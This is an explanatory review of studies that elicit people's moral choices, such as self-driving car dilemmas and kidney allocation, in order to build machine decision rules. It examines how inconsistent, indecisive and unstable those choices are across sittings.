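# Inconsistency, indecision and instability in people's choices on machine moral dilemmas

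## How surveys ask people what a machine should do

Moral preference elicitation is the practice of putting moral dilemmas to people, recording which option they choose and fitting a mathematical model to the choices. The purpose is usually to design a machine that will make similar decisions as the people surveyed would. Two decisions recur in the research: how a self-driving car should act when it cannot avoid killing someone, and which patient should receive a donated kidney when several need it. The method works only if each person's answers are consistent with a fixed ranking of the options. Several of the researchers who developed it have since gathered evidence that people's answers are often inconsistent with such a ranking.

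In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, drinking and young dependants. For example, Patient A might be 30 years old, have no dependent children and have had three alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, while Patient B is 50, has one dependent child and had one drink a day. They chose the subject partly because algorithms already do some of this work. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, and in many exchanges a computer does the matching.

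The best-known car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In one of them, the brakes of a self-driving car fail. Visitors say whether the car should stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

Both examples are pairwise comparisons, in which the respondent sees two options and says which one to favour. Researchers like this format because people understand it quickly. The two examples are also forced choices, because the respondent must answer A or B. Some surveys include a third option, such as "flip a coin", for people who would rather favour neither side.

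### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, wanted to measure many moral preferences at once. Combining a dozen of them yields millions of possible scenarios, far more than an ordinary survey can cover, so the team built a website that people would visit for fun and share. Visitors judged as many dilemmas as they liked, in sessions of 13. Each dilemma had two groups of one to five characters, drawn from 20 types, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One group would live and the other would die, and the visitor clicked on the preferable outcome. Visitors could not choose to treat the two groups alike, a restriction that later researchers challenged.

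The dilemmas varied nine factors. Every session included two dilemmas for each of six factors: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, women against men, the young against the elderly, the fit against the less fit, and people of higher social status against people of lower status. Software randomly set the other three factors in each of these dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether that group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The one remaining dilemma in the session was entirely random.

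The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues calculated how much each attribute changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varied (the average marginal component effect). Respondents most strongly favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Being young rather than elderly raised a character's chance of survival by 0.49, which means that about three in four answers spared the young when the two groups faced each other. Preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people were weaker but clear.

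Preferences also varied by country. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each into three clusters with similar preferences, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American countries.

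Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat these figures as the final word on what societies want, because the visitors selected themselves. A more important limit for this report is that the largest collection of answers to machine dilemmas contains almost no evidence on whether a person would give the same answer on another day. The site generated its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so even returning visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

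### From answers to decisions

The Moral Machine began as an attempt to understand how people judge such cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, saw a further use for the data. Philosophers have not agreed on the principles a car should follow, they argue, but engineers can still automate the decision by aggregating people's opinions. Their proposal has four steps:

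1. Collect pairwise comparisons from many people, ideally a few dozen from each.
2. Learn a model of each person, in the form of a list of weights that express how much each feature of an outcome counts for or against it. For the Moral Machine there were 23 features, among them the number of characters of each type.
3. Average everyone's weights into one summary model.
4. When a real dilemma arises, use the summary model to score each outcome still open to the car, and take the one with the highest score.

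Noothigattu and colleagues propose an election in which models stand in for the voters. They proved that, for models of this type, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under nearly all the familiar voting rules, so the car does not have to poll a million models just before a crash. They intended the procedure as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

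Noothigattu and colleagues built the system from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. In 3,000 test cases with two options each, the summary model picked the winner of the full vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This figure measures how little the averaging in step 3 loses, not how well the models match the people. The researchers could not check that match in this way because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new case. They also had only about 14 answers from each person. In a simulation with artificial voters whose true weights they knew, the learned models produced the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100.

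Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors knew little about the dilemmas or rushed through them, and that their answers may be inconsistent. They believe much of this noise cancels out in the later steps. It will if the errors scatter evenly around what each person really prefers, but averaging does not remove an error that pushes most people's answers in the same direction.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of general health into eight patient profiles and had 289 people judge all 28 possible pairs. They turned the answers into a score for each profile and used the scores only to choose between plans that tied for the largest possible number of transplants. Even so, in their simulations the exchange matched patients with the top profile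 nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. They call the work a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange.

Others took up the voting idea under the name "virtual democracy". *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests new voting rules on models learned from Moral Machine answers, one model per country, but warns that its results do not show that such models are fit for real applications. Two papers from 2026 also use Moral Machine data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a study of collective consent, again treats each country as a single voter with learned weights. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* compares robots controlled by language models against the site's published scores for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico.

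### The logit model

Step 2 of the voting proposal needs a rule that connects weights to answers. The most common rule in this literature is the logit model, also called the Bradley-Terry model when the options come in pairs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted it to each participant in their repeated kidney surveys. It has this form:

log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

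P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the person chooses A or B. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, P(A)/P(B). On the right, a₁ and b₁ are the values of the first feature (age, say) for A and B, and w₁ is the weight the person gives to that feature. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its features, so the whole right-hand side is A's utility minus B's. If we call that difference the gap, then P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

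In the kidney question from the beginning, a respondent's weights might be −0.05 for each year of age, −0.1 for each daily drink and +0.3 for each dependent child. Patient A is 20 years younger than B, which adds 1.0 to A's score relative to B's. A's two extra daily drinks subtract 0.2, and having one fewer dependent child subtracts 0.3. That leaves a gap of 0.5 in A's favour, which the formula converts to a 62% chance that the respondent chooses A. If B were 70 years old and the two patients had the same number of daily drinks and dependent children, the gap would be 2 and the chance of choosing A would be 88%.

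So the respondent will sometimes choose the patient with the lower utility, and will do so more often the closer the two utilities are. If the respondent answers the same question twice with the same weights, and the two answers are independent draws from the model, the chance that they differ is 2 × P(A) × P(B).

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance that two answers differ |
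|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

A person whose weights never change will thus reverse nearly half of the very close calls, so a changed answer is not by itself evidence against fixed weights. The better evidence is how often answers change, and whether they change mainly when the gap between the options is small.

The percentages can reflect disagreement between people as well as one person's wavering. Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers of all 289 participants and modelled the chance of choosing patient A over patient B as A's score divided by the sum of both scores. The logarithm of a score is a utility. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model gives a randomly picked participant an 81% chance (1/1.236) of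 choosing the healthy patient. Every participant may waver, or about four in five may always choose the healthy patient while the rest always choose the other. Only repeated questions to the same people can separate these cases. The ratio of the scores reflects how seldom people chose the patient with cancer in remission. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it does not show that saving the healthy patient is more than four times as important.

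Noothigattu and colleagues used a close relative of the logit model, in which the chance follows the cumulative normal curve. This curve has much the same S shape, and everything above about close cases also applies.

### What the method takes for granted

Anyone who turns survey answers into a machine's weights in this way assumes that each person has a ranking of the options and that the answers reveal it, with some noise. They also assume that the ranking stays the same at least from the day of the survey to the day the machine acts, and that someone who must pick A or B and picks A prefers A. These assumptions are standard. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, note that the usual methods presuppose stable preferences, often with utilities that are simple weighted sums. Boerstler and colleagues add that researchers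 nearly always survey each person only once, so they cannot tell whether the answers would have been different on another day. McElfresh and colleagues object to the assumption that people always have a strict preference to report.

Answers can depart from this picture in four distinct ways. Suppose a respondent called Maria judges three kidney patients, Ann, Ben and Carla.

A person's answers to different questions are inconsistent when no single ranking fits them all. In one sitting, Maria gives the kidney to Ann over Ben, to Ben over Carla, and to Carla over Ann. She has answered each question only once, but no ranking of the three patients fits all her choices.

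A person's choices are unstable if they answer the same question differently at different times, though nothing relevant has changed. For example, Maria chooses Ann over Ben on Monday, then chooses Ben on Thursday when given the same details. If she had read in between that Ann's transplant was likely to fail, the change would not count as instability, because she would be responding to new information.

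An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence in which questions or options appear. Suppose half of the participants judge a pair that includes a very heavy drinker before they judge Ann and Ben, and the other half judge it afterwards. If Ann wins clearly more often in one half than in the other, the order has affected people's answers. Researchers can detect this without asking anybody the same question twice. An order effect also shifts answers in a particular direction, which instability need not do. The position of the options on the screen can matter in the same way, so Freedman and colleagues reversed it for half of their participants. This balances out the effect in the group's average but does not remove it from each person's answers.

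Indecision means declining to favour either option when the survey allows it. Maria is shown two patients, Ann and Ben, and presses a button marked "flip a coin". If she presses it every time the pair comes up, her answers are stable and consistent. Without that button, she would have to choose one of the patients, and the researcher would record her choice as a preference.

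## Contradictions among answers given in one sitting

Maria chose Ann over Ben, Ben over Carla and Carla over Ann. Her choices break the rule of transitivity, under which a person who favours A over B and B over C must also favour A over C. Researchers have three tests of consistency that do not require asking any question twice, namely transitivity, dominance and a revealed-preference test from economics.

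### Three tests of consistency

A careless respondent might answer as Maria did, but so might a careful one. Suppose Maria wants to favour younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependent children, and the three patients look like this:

| Patient | Age | Drinks per day | Dependent children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 50 | 2 | 2 |

Maria gives the kidney to whichever patient is better on more of the three features. Ann beats Ben on age and children, Ben beats Carla on age and drinking, and Carla beats Ann on drinking and children. Maria applies the same rule each time and makes no mistakes, yet no ranking fits her answers, because Ann's utility would have to exceed Ben's, Ben's exceed Carla's, and Carla's exceed Ann's.

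A logit model that gives each patient a separate score would fit these answers best with three equal scores. It would then predict that Maria had a 50% chance of choosing either patient in every pair, as if she had been guessing. A machine that compared two patients and then compared the winner with the third would always give the kidney to the patient left out of the first comparison.

Dominance is a weaker requirement, that people never choose an option that is worse on every feature they care about. To test for violations, a researcher must know or assume what the respondent values, because someone who thinks drinking is irrelevant does not violate dominance by choosing a heavy drinker over an otherwise identical light drinker.

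Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put two questions of this kind into each session of a repeated kidney survey. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life from the transplant, while the second would gain none, was certain to reject the kidney, and was no better on any of the eight features shown. Of 1,410 participants, 183 failed at least one such question. The researchers used these questions as attention checks and excluded sessions in which people failed them. This was sensible, since most of the failures were probably slips, but it means the remaining answers come from people selected partly for consistency.

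Economists developed the revealed-preference test for shoppers. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that the first is at least as good to them. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among such choices. If a chain of choices reveals that x is at least as good as y, no other choice may reveal that y is strictly better than x. GARP can connect choices from different menus because it assumes that people prefer more of a good to less.

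### How many cycles would guessing produce?

A person who flips a coin for each of the three pairs can produce eight patterns of answers. Six match the six possible rankings of three patients, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so coin flipping produces a cycle 25% of the time. If four in five respondents to a survey guessed and nobody else produced a cycle, the survey would find cycles in about 20% of its respondents. A 20% cycle rate therefore doesn't show that the other 80% had a ranking.

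People with fixed weights produce some cycles too. Under the logit model, if the utilities of three patients are spaced one unit apart, a respondent will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. If they are spaced two units apart, the figure falls to about 3%. An occasional cycle among patients of similar merit is therefore weak evidence against a fixed ranking.

Adding patients makes the test much stronger. Eight patients form 28 pairs, which can be answered in about 268 million ways. Only 40,320 of those correspond to a ranking, so someone guessing at random would produce one about once in 6,700 attempts. The eight patients also form 56 groups of three, and a guesser would produce cycles in 14 of them on average, out of a maximum of 20.

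### The kidney survey that could have counted cycles

Freedman and colleagues collected this kind of data by having each participant judge all 28 pairs of eight patients. They write that people's moral judgments are inconsistent both within and between individuals, but they do not report the number of individual cycles. They report only how often people chose each patient and the scores derived from those choices.

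The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems won 94.0% of comparisons. Every opponent was older, drank more or had had skin cancer, and none had a compensating advantage. In about 120 of the 2,023 choices involving this patient, respondents therefore chose someone whom most people would consider worse.

Some of those choices may reflect unusual values. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reanalysed the same survey and noted that participants sometimes chose the frequent drinker over an otherwise identical patient who rarely drank. She treated the variation as disagreement between people and fitted a spread of possible weights instead of a single list. Some of the choices may also be slips, since the fastest participant finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per question.

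The individual answers could help to show whether a person really favours heavy drinkers or just made a slip. Four of the 28 pairs differ only in drinking, so a person with that preference should choose the heavy drinker in all four, while a person who slipped would probably do so in only one.

Later kidney studies mostly don't measure whether a person's answers contradict each other. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) calculate that 17.31% of answers to 14 kidney questions favored the patient whom the majority rejected. This figure measures disagreement between people, and it could be the same even if each person's answers were perfectly consistent.

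Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, come closer to measuring individual consistency. They trained a separate model on each person's kidney choices, for 30 people in one dataset and 80 in another, and tested it on answers they had held back. The models predicted 89% to 92% of those answers, so most people were clearly not guessing. But a single model trained on everyone's answers did nearly as well, at 87% to 92%, which suggests that most people agreed on many of the questions. Predictable choices can also be intransitive, since a model could learn to predict Maria's rule perfectly even though her choices form cycles.

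Most surveys are designed in ways that make cycles hard to detect. To find one directly, a researcher needs the same person's answers to all three pairs formed from three options. The Moral Machine drew its dilemmas from millions of possibilities, and Keswani and colleagues generated most of their patients at random. Random generation is good for estimating weights, but it almost never pairs the same patient with a second alternative. The rate of cycles in individuals' choices about cars therefore remains untested in the Moral Machine data, and Freedman and colleagues did not report the rate for choices about kidneys.

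### A revealed-preference test of moral trade-offs

The best evidence that people can judge moral trade-offs consistently comes from a dilemma about war. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can fight the enemy army, which kills soldiers on both sides, or bomb civilians, which saves soldiers by making the enemy surrender sooner. It can also combine the two, and respondents chose the combination they felt was morally right.

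Each respondent saw 21 versions of the dilemma, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed. Two of the versions show how a contradiction can arise:

- In one, a respondent may choose 3 million civilian deaths and no soldier deaths over 1 million civilian and 4 million soldier deaths.
- In the other, the same respondent may choose 1 million civilian and 4 million soldier deaths over 2 million civilian deaths and no soldier deaths.

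Together these answers imply that 3 million civilian deaths are better than 2 million when no soldiers die in either case. That violates GARP, and nobody who wants fewer deaths can rank the options that way.

Respondents answered all 21 versions once with both groups described as unwilling participants in the war, and again with either the civilians described as having supported the war or the soldiers as having volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues counted GARP violations separately for each description. Each set of 21 answers could contain up to 152 violations.

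| Respondents, both groups unwilling | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose at least one compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated, answering at random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated, random but matching the participants' average response to the numbers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated, fully consistent except for one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

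Under the other two descriptions, 77% and 78% of participants never violated GARP. These overall figures slightly overstate people's consistency, because someone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, cannot violate GARP. The row for compromisers is more informative, because these people sometimes chose to kill some civilians to save some soldiers and so had many opportunities to contradict themselves. Most of them never did, and they also did better than the simulated respondents who made a single mistake.

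Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an intuitive system for weighing moral values against one another. They argue that nobody could keep track of so many earlier choices by deliberate reasoning. They were challenging the psychologist Joshua Greene, whose dual-process theory attributes some moral judgments to an emotional alarm against doing harm and others to reasoning about costs and benefits. Greene answered that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded in *Reply to Greene* that it still cannot explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice. The finding that people's answers are consistent does not depend on who is right about what produces them.

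The study shows that people can make moral trade-offs consistently. It is less clear how far this result applies to machine dilemmas. The war dilemma involves two quantities, both counts of lives, and in most versions respondents could choose a point between the extremes. A kidney question may involve eight features of different kinds, such as years on a waiting list and past crimes, and the respondent usually has to pick one patient. It is easier to give consistent answers about how many soldiers are worth one civilian than about how many years of waiting are worth one dependent child.

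The respondents' rankings also changed with the description of the war, and 78% of respondents gave at least some different answers under the two descriptions. On average the answers changed in the expected direction, with people accepting more civilian deaths if the civilians had supported the war. Guzmán and colleagues infer that people construct a ranking for the situation in front of them and do not keep it afterwards. If so, a person can pass every consistency test in one sitting and still have no lasting ranking for a machine to copy.

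### Approving of a car and refusing to buy it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather not buy one. This looks like a contradiction, because if it is right for a car to kill one passenger to save several pedestrians, it is also right when the passenger is the person answering. Someone who endorses the rule but exempts themselves seems to reject it in the one case where it would harm them.

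The answers can nevertheless fit a single ranking. Suppose a respondent cares only about her own risk of death, and suppose that risk, per million trips, depends on her car and on everyone else's as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 10 | 22 |
| Her car protects her | 8 | 20 |

She would rather have every car minimise deaths than have every car protect its passengers, because 10 is less than 20. She would also rather own a protective car whatever other people drive, because 8 is less than 10 if their cars minimise deaths and 20 is less than 22 if their cars are protective. Her ranking of the four situations has no cycle, and neither answer violates dominance. She is choosing a rule for all cars in the first answer and a car for herself in the second.

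However, most people who approve of such cars are presumably making a moral judgment rather than calculating their own risk. Their reluctance to buy one may be a conflict between what they think is right and what they want. That conflict does not make their moral ranking inconsistent, because they can want a protective car without judging it morally better. A survey could test for a moral inconsistency by asking what the car *should* do, first with a stranger in the passenger seat and then with the respondent there. If the answers differed, the respondent would have to give up one of them or defend giving their own life extra weight.

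The gap between approving and buying is therefore better understood as two answers to two different questions. This makes the answers harder to use, because a car's designers must still decide which question to ask. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged as observers, so its data cannot show what they would accept from a car of their own.

### What people say matters and what their choices imply

People can also contradict themselves by stating one principle and choosing by another. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked participants who had finished all five sessions to rate how strongly each of the eight patient features had influenced their choices, to rank the features by influence, and to describe their strategy. The researchers also inferred each feature's importance from the participants' choices and report that the stated and inferred preferences differed.

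A deviation of this kind may mean that people do not know how they decide, but it could also come from the scale on which importance is measured. The respondent in the logit example gives a weight of −0.05 to each year of age and +0.3 to each dependent child. She could truthfully say that a child counts for more than a year of age, or even five years. But if the patients range from 30 to 70 years old and have between zero and two children, age can shift the utility gap by 2.0 and children by only 0.6. Age will then decide more of her choices and will rank as the more important feature in a model. A model may also misdescribe someone like Maria, who counts advantages and does not use weights.

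People often state principles too vaguely for their later choices to contradict them. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues asked people which patient features should count, then showed each person two patients who differed on just two of the features that person had named, with one feature favouring each patient. Someone who has said only that both features matter can choose either patient without contradiction. They are committed to an answer only if they have also said which feature takes priority, for example that "dependants always come before age".

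Asking people for a general moral theory has not worked better so far. In a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) built three tools meant to identify the moral theory a user prefers, so that a machine could follow it. The classifications from all three tools predicted users' moral judgments poorly, including those from a tool based on scales that psychologists had already validated. The study had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Its results also cannot show whether the users failed to apply their own theories or the tools assigned them the wrong ones.

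If a person's principles and choices conflict, there is a case for following either, since choosing forces people to settle trade-offs that general principles leave open, but principles can correct for biases that people would disown. Freedman and colleagues started with stated principles. They asked 100 people which patient characteristics ought to count, then had others choose between patients who differed on the three most popular answers. Most people did not think race should count, so the patient descriptions left it out, and racial bias in the choices could not directly affect the weights. The researchers acknowledge that subtler biases could still enter through the remaining characteristics.

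## Changed answers when the same question returns

The contradictions described so far can all arise in a single sitting. Testing whether an answer lasts requires asking the same person the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues did this with choices between two kidney patients, and Keswani and colleagues followed with a larger survey of the same kind. People almost always repeated their answers to questions on which nearly everyone agreed, but most changed their answer at least once on questions that divided opinion.

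### Measuring response stability

Suppose Maria judges Ann and Ben in ten sessions and chooses Ann eight times. Her response stability for that pair is 80%. If a person answers a question n times and gives their more frequent answer k times, then:

response stability = k / n

The remaining 20% of Maria's answers differ from her usual one, and this share is her instability. A researcher who surveyed her only once would have a one-in-five chance of recording one of these answers.

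Response stability cannot fall below 50%, because the more frequent of two answers always makes up at least half of the total. Guessing scores higher than that on average, because one answer will usually come up more often by chance and be counted as the person's usual answer. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would average 75% over two repetitions, about 62% over ten and 59% over 20. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many times people answered.

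| Chance of giving one's usual answer | Average score, 10 repetitions | Average score, 20 repetitions | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 62% | 48% |
| 70% | 71% | 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 18% |

The last column applies the earlier formula, 2 × P(A) × P(B), and is needed to compare these results with studies that ask each question only twice. If everyone gave their usual answer 86% of the time, a person's two answers to the same question would differ about 24% of the time.

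That figure is lower if some people are more consistent than others. Suppose half of a group never change their answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time. People still give their usual answer 86% of the time on average, but two answers from the same person differ 0% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second, or 20% overall.

### The first repeated kidney survey

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited online. They asked participants to complete ten sessions over two weeks, five a week, and to judge 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. To make these repeats harder to notice, the researchers used random combinations of features for nearly all the other pairs and shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left.

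In Study One, the patients differed in life expectancy gained, dependent children, drinking and past crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, hours of work they could do after the transplant, and weight. The researchers designed three of the six repeated pairs in each study to be easy and three to divide opinion. They counted a pair as controversial if fewer than 75% of all answers favoured the same patient. All three pairs designed to divide opinion met that standard in Study Two, but only one did in Study One.

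The most evenly divided pair came from Study Two. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, would be able to work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants, had waited three years, would be able to work 40 hours a week and was obese.

| Repeated pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average response stability |
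|---|---|---|
| Study Two, three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Study Two, first controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, second controversial pair (described above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Study One, the controversial pair | 59.0% | 89.7% |

These averages cover the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested. Instability on the controversial pairs ranged from 10.3% to 14.2%. The researchers give a range of "around 10-18%" in the published abstract, but none of the controversial pairs in their tables comes near 18%. In their discussion they give 10 to 15%, which fits the tables. On these pairs, about one in every seven to ten answers in a one-off survey would differ from the person's usual answer.

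The averages combine people who differed widely in consistency. Only 5 of the 52 participants in Study Two gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. On any one controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while eight or nine scored below 70%. (The counts in this table add up to 55 people, not 52, so they may be slightly off.) Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 repetitions would score below 70% nearly nine times in ten, so we can't tell from the survey whether those eight or nine people had a weak preference or none.

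Most people had a lasting preference even on the most divided pair. The participants split almost evenly between the two patients, so answers from two different people would differ about half the time. Two answers from the same person differed only about 20% of the time, a figure calculated from the average stability and its spread. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each tended to stick with one patient.

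Accidental clicks probably explain few of the changes. After each choice in Study Two, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs.

Because the patients' positions were shuffled, someone who always chose the patient on the left would look as unstable as someone who flipped a coin, although their rule never changed. Some of the instability Boerstler and colleagues measured may therefore be an order effect. It still counts as instability, because a patient's position on the screen is irrelevant to who should get the kidney. A survey could avoid order effects by keeping each patient in the same position, but this would not prevent changes that come from the person's mood or a change of mind.

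These rates also don't show that anyone's underlying weights changed. The logit model predicts that a person with fixed weights and a utility gap of 2 would change their answer 21% of the time, close to the 20% observed on the most divided pair.

### A larger survey with more trade-offs

Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of 60 pairs of patients each. They described every patient by eight features and repeated six pairs twice in each session, again shuffling positions and feature order. They chose the repeated pairs from 17 candidates they had tested on 67 other people.

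The six pairs had three levels of trade-off. In the two easiest pairs, one feature was meant to favour one patient and the other seven to favour the other. In the middle two, each patient was better on two features and the remaining four were equal. In the two hardest, the patients differed on everything, and the researchers aimed to give each patient the advantage on four features. One of the hardest pairs looked like this:

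| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent children | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Someone who cares most about children will choose Patient B here, and someone who cares most about crime will choose Patient A. A respondent who cares about both has to decide how much crime outweighs two additional children, and their answer can change if they weigh the two differently the next time.

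Keswani and colleagues measured response stability with the same formula and analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time. They were clearly more stable on the two easiest pairs than on the other four. They still changed many answers on the middle pairs, where half of the features were equal, so answers can change even without eight conflicting features.

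The upper end of that range, 20%, is higher than any figure in Boerstler and colleagues' tables, and the difference is larger than it looks once the number of repetitions is taken into account. Participants in the bigger survey judged each repeated pair at most six to ten times, depending on how many sessions they completed. Someone guessing at random would show an instability of 34 to 38% over that many answers, so 20% is more than half the guessing level. In Study Two, 14% was only about a third of that study's guessing level. The larger number of features may have made the choices harder, but the samples also differed. Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on earlier online tasks, so their participants may have been more careful than most.

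Both teams asked each repeated question twice in a session (Boerstler and colleagues only in Study Two), but they combined all the answers into one score. It would help to know how often people changed their answer within a session. A person who favours Patient A and then Patient B within half an hour has probably not revised their moral views. If the changes occurred mainly between sessions, changes in mood or opinion would be more plausible explanations.

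### How far the kidney results reach

Both surveys lost many participants. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 63% of the people they recruited in each study, and Keswani and colleagues analysed 29%. Only 132 of the 1,410 people in the larger survey completed all five sessions with valid answers. People who return several times are probably more careful than those who leave. If so, answers in an ordinary survey sample are less stable than these studies found. But they could also be more stable, since people who judge hundreds of pairs may become bored and pay less attention than people who answer a single short survey.

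The samples in the first survey were also small. With 52 people and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the average stability on a controversial pair is uncertain by about four points in either direction. For the controversial pair in Study One, which had only 19 participants, the uncertainty is about seven points. The difference between 85.8% and 89.7% may therefore be due to chance.

The respondents were members of the public who had nothing at stake. Both teams point out that doctors might answer differently, and Boerstler and colleagues say the same of kidney patients. It is hard to predict whether they would change their answers more or less often. A transplant doctor who applies written criteria might give the same answer every time, but one who has seen many patients might notice more considerations on each side and waver more. A hospital that wants an algorithm to follow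 its doctors' judgments would have to ask them the same questions more than once.

The surveys also covered a short period. In the larger one, sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Some participants may have recognised the repeated pairs and tried to be consistent, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. An allocation algorithm might be in use for years, and Keswani and colleagues expect preferences to change more over longer periods, so the surveys may understate the instability that matters to a hospital.

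### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Psychologists have tested whether people's moral answers change over longer gaps, using sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one death to prevent several others. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle.

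On average, 14% of people switched from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% in the surgeon dilemma to 20% in the gas dilemma. These reversals were usually more than small movements around the midpoint. The average was about three and a half points, while the smallest possible is two, from just below the midpoint to just above it.

The reversals were also spread widely across the sample, with over half of the participants reversing at least one of their six judgments but only about 5% reversing three or more. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, again about a week later, an average of 12% reversed their previous judgment. People who had changed their answer between the first two weeks were more likely to change it again. One would expect this if some people have a weak preference on a dilemma and others a strong one, because those with a weak preference could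 change sides any time they answer again.

The range of 8 to 20% measures something different from the instability in the kidney surveys, although the figures are similar. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted people who changed sides between two particular occasions. The 14% instability in the first kidney survey is the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one. When converted to the chance that two answers differ, the kidney figure is roughly 20% for the controversial pairs, higher than the 14% average for the dilemmas.

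But answers about kidneys are not necessarily less stable. People who judged the dilemmas could answer "neither", and about another 11% switched to or from that answer between the first two weeks. If they had been forced to choose a side, some would have counted as reversals. Boerstler and colleagues also selected their controversial pairs to divide opinion. On the uncontroversial pairs, two answers would differ only about 1 or 2% of the time.

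In the dilemma study, each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order every week, and the researchers changed only the characters' names. A change in question order therefore cannot have caused the reversals, though it might have caused some of those in the kidney surveys.

### Are moral answers less stable than other answers?

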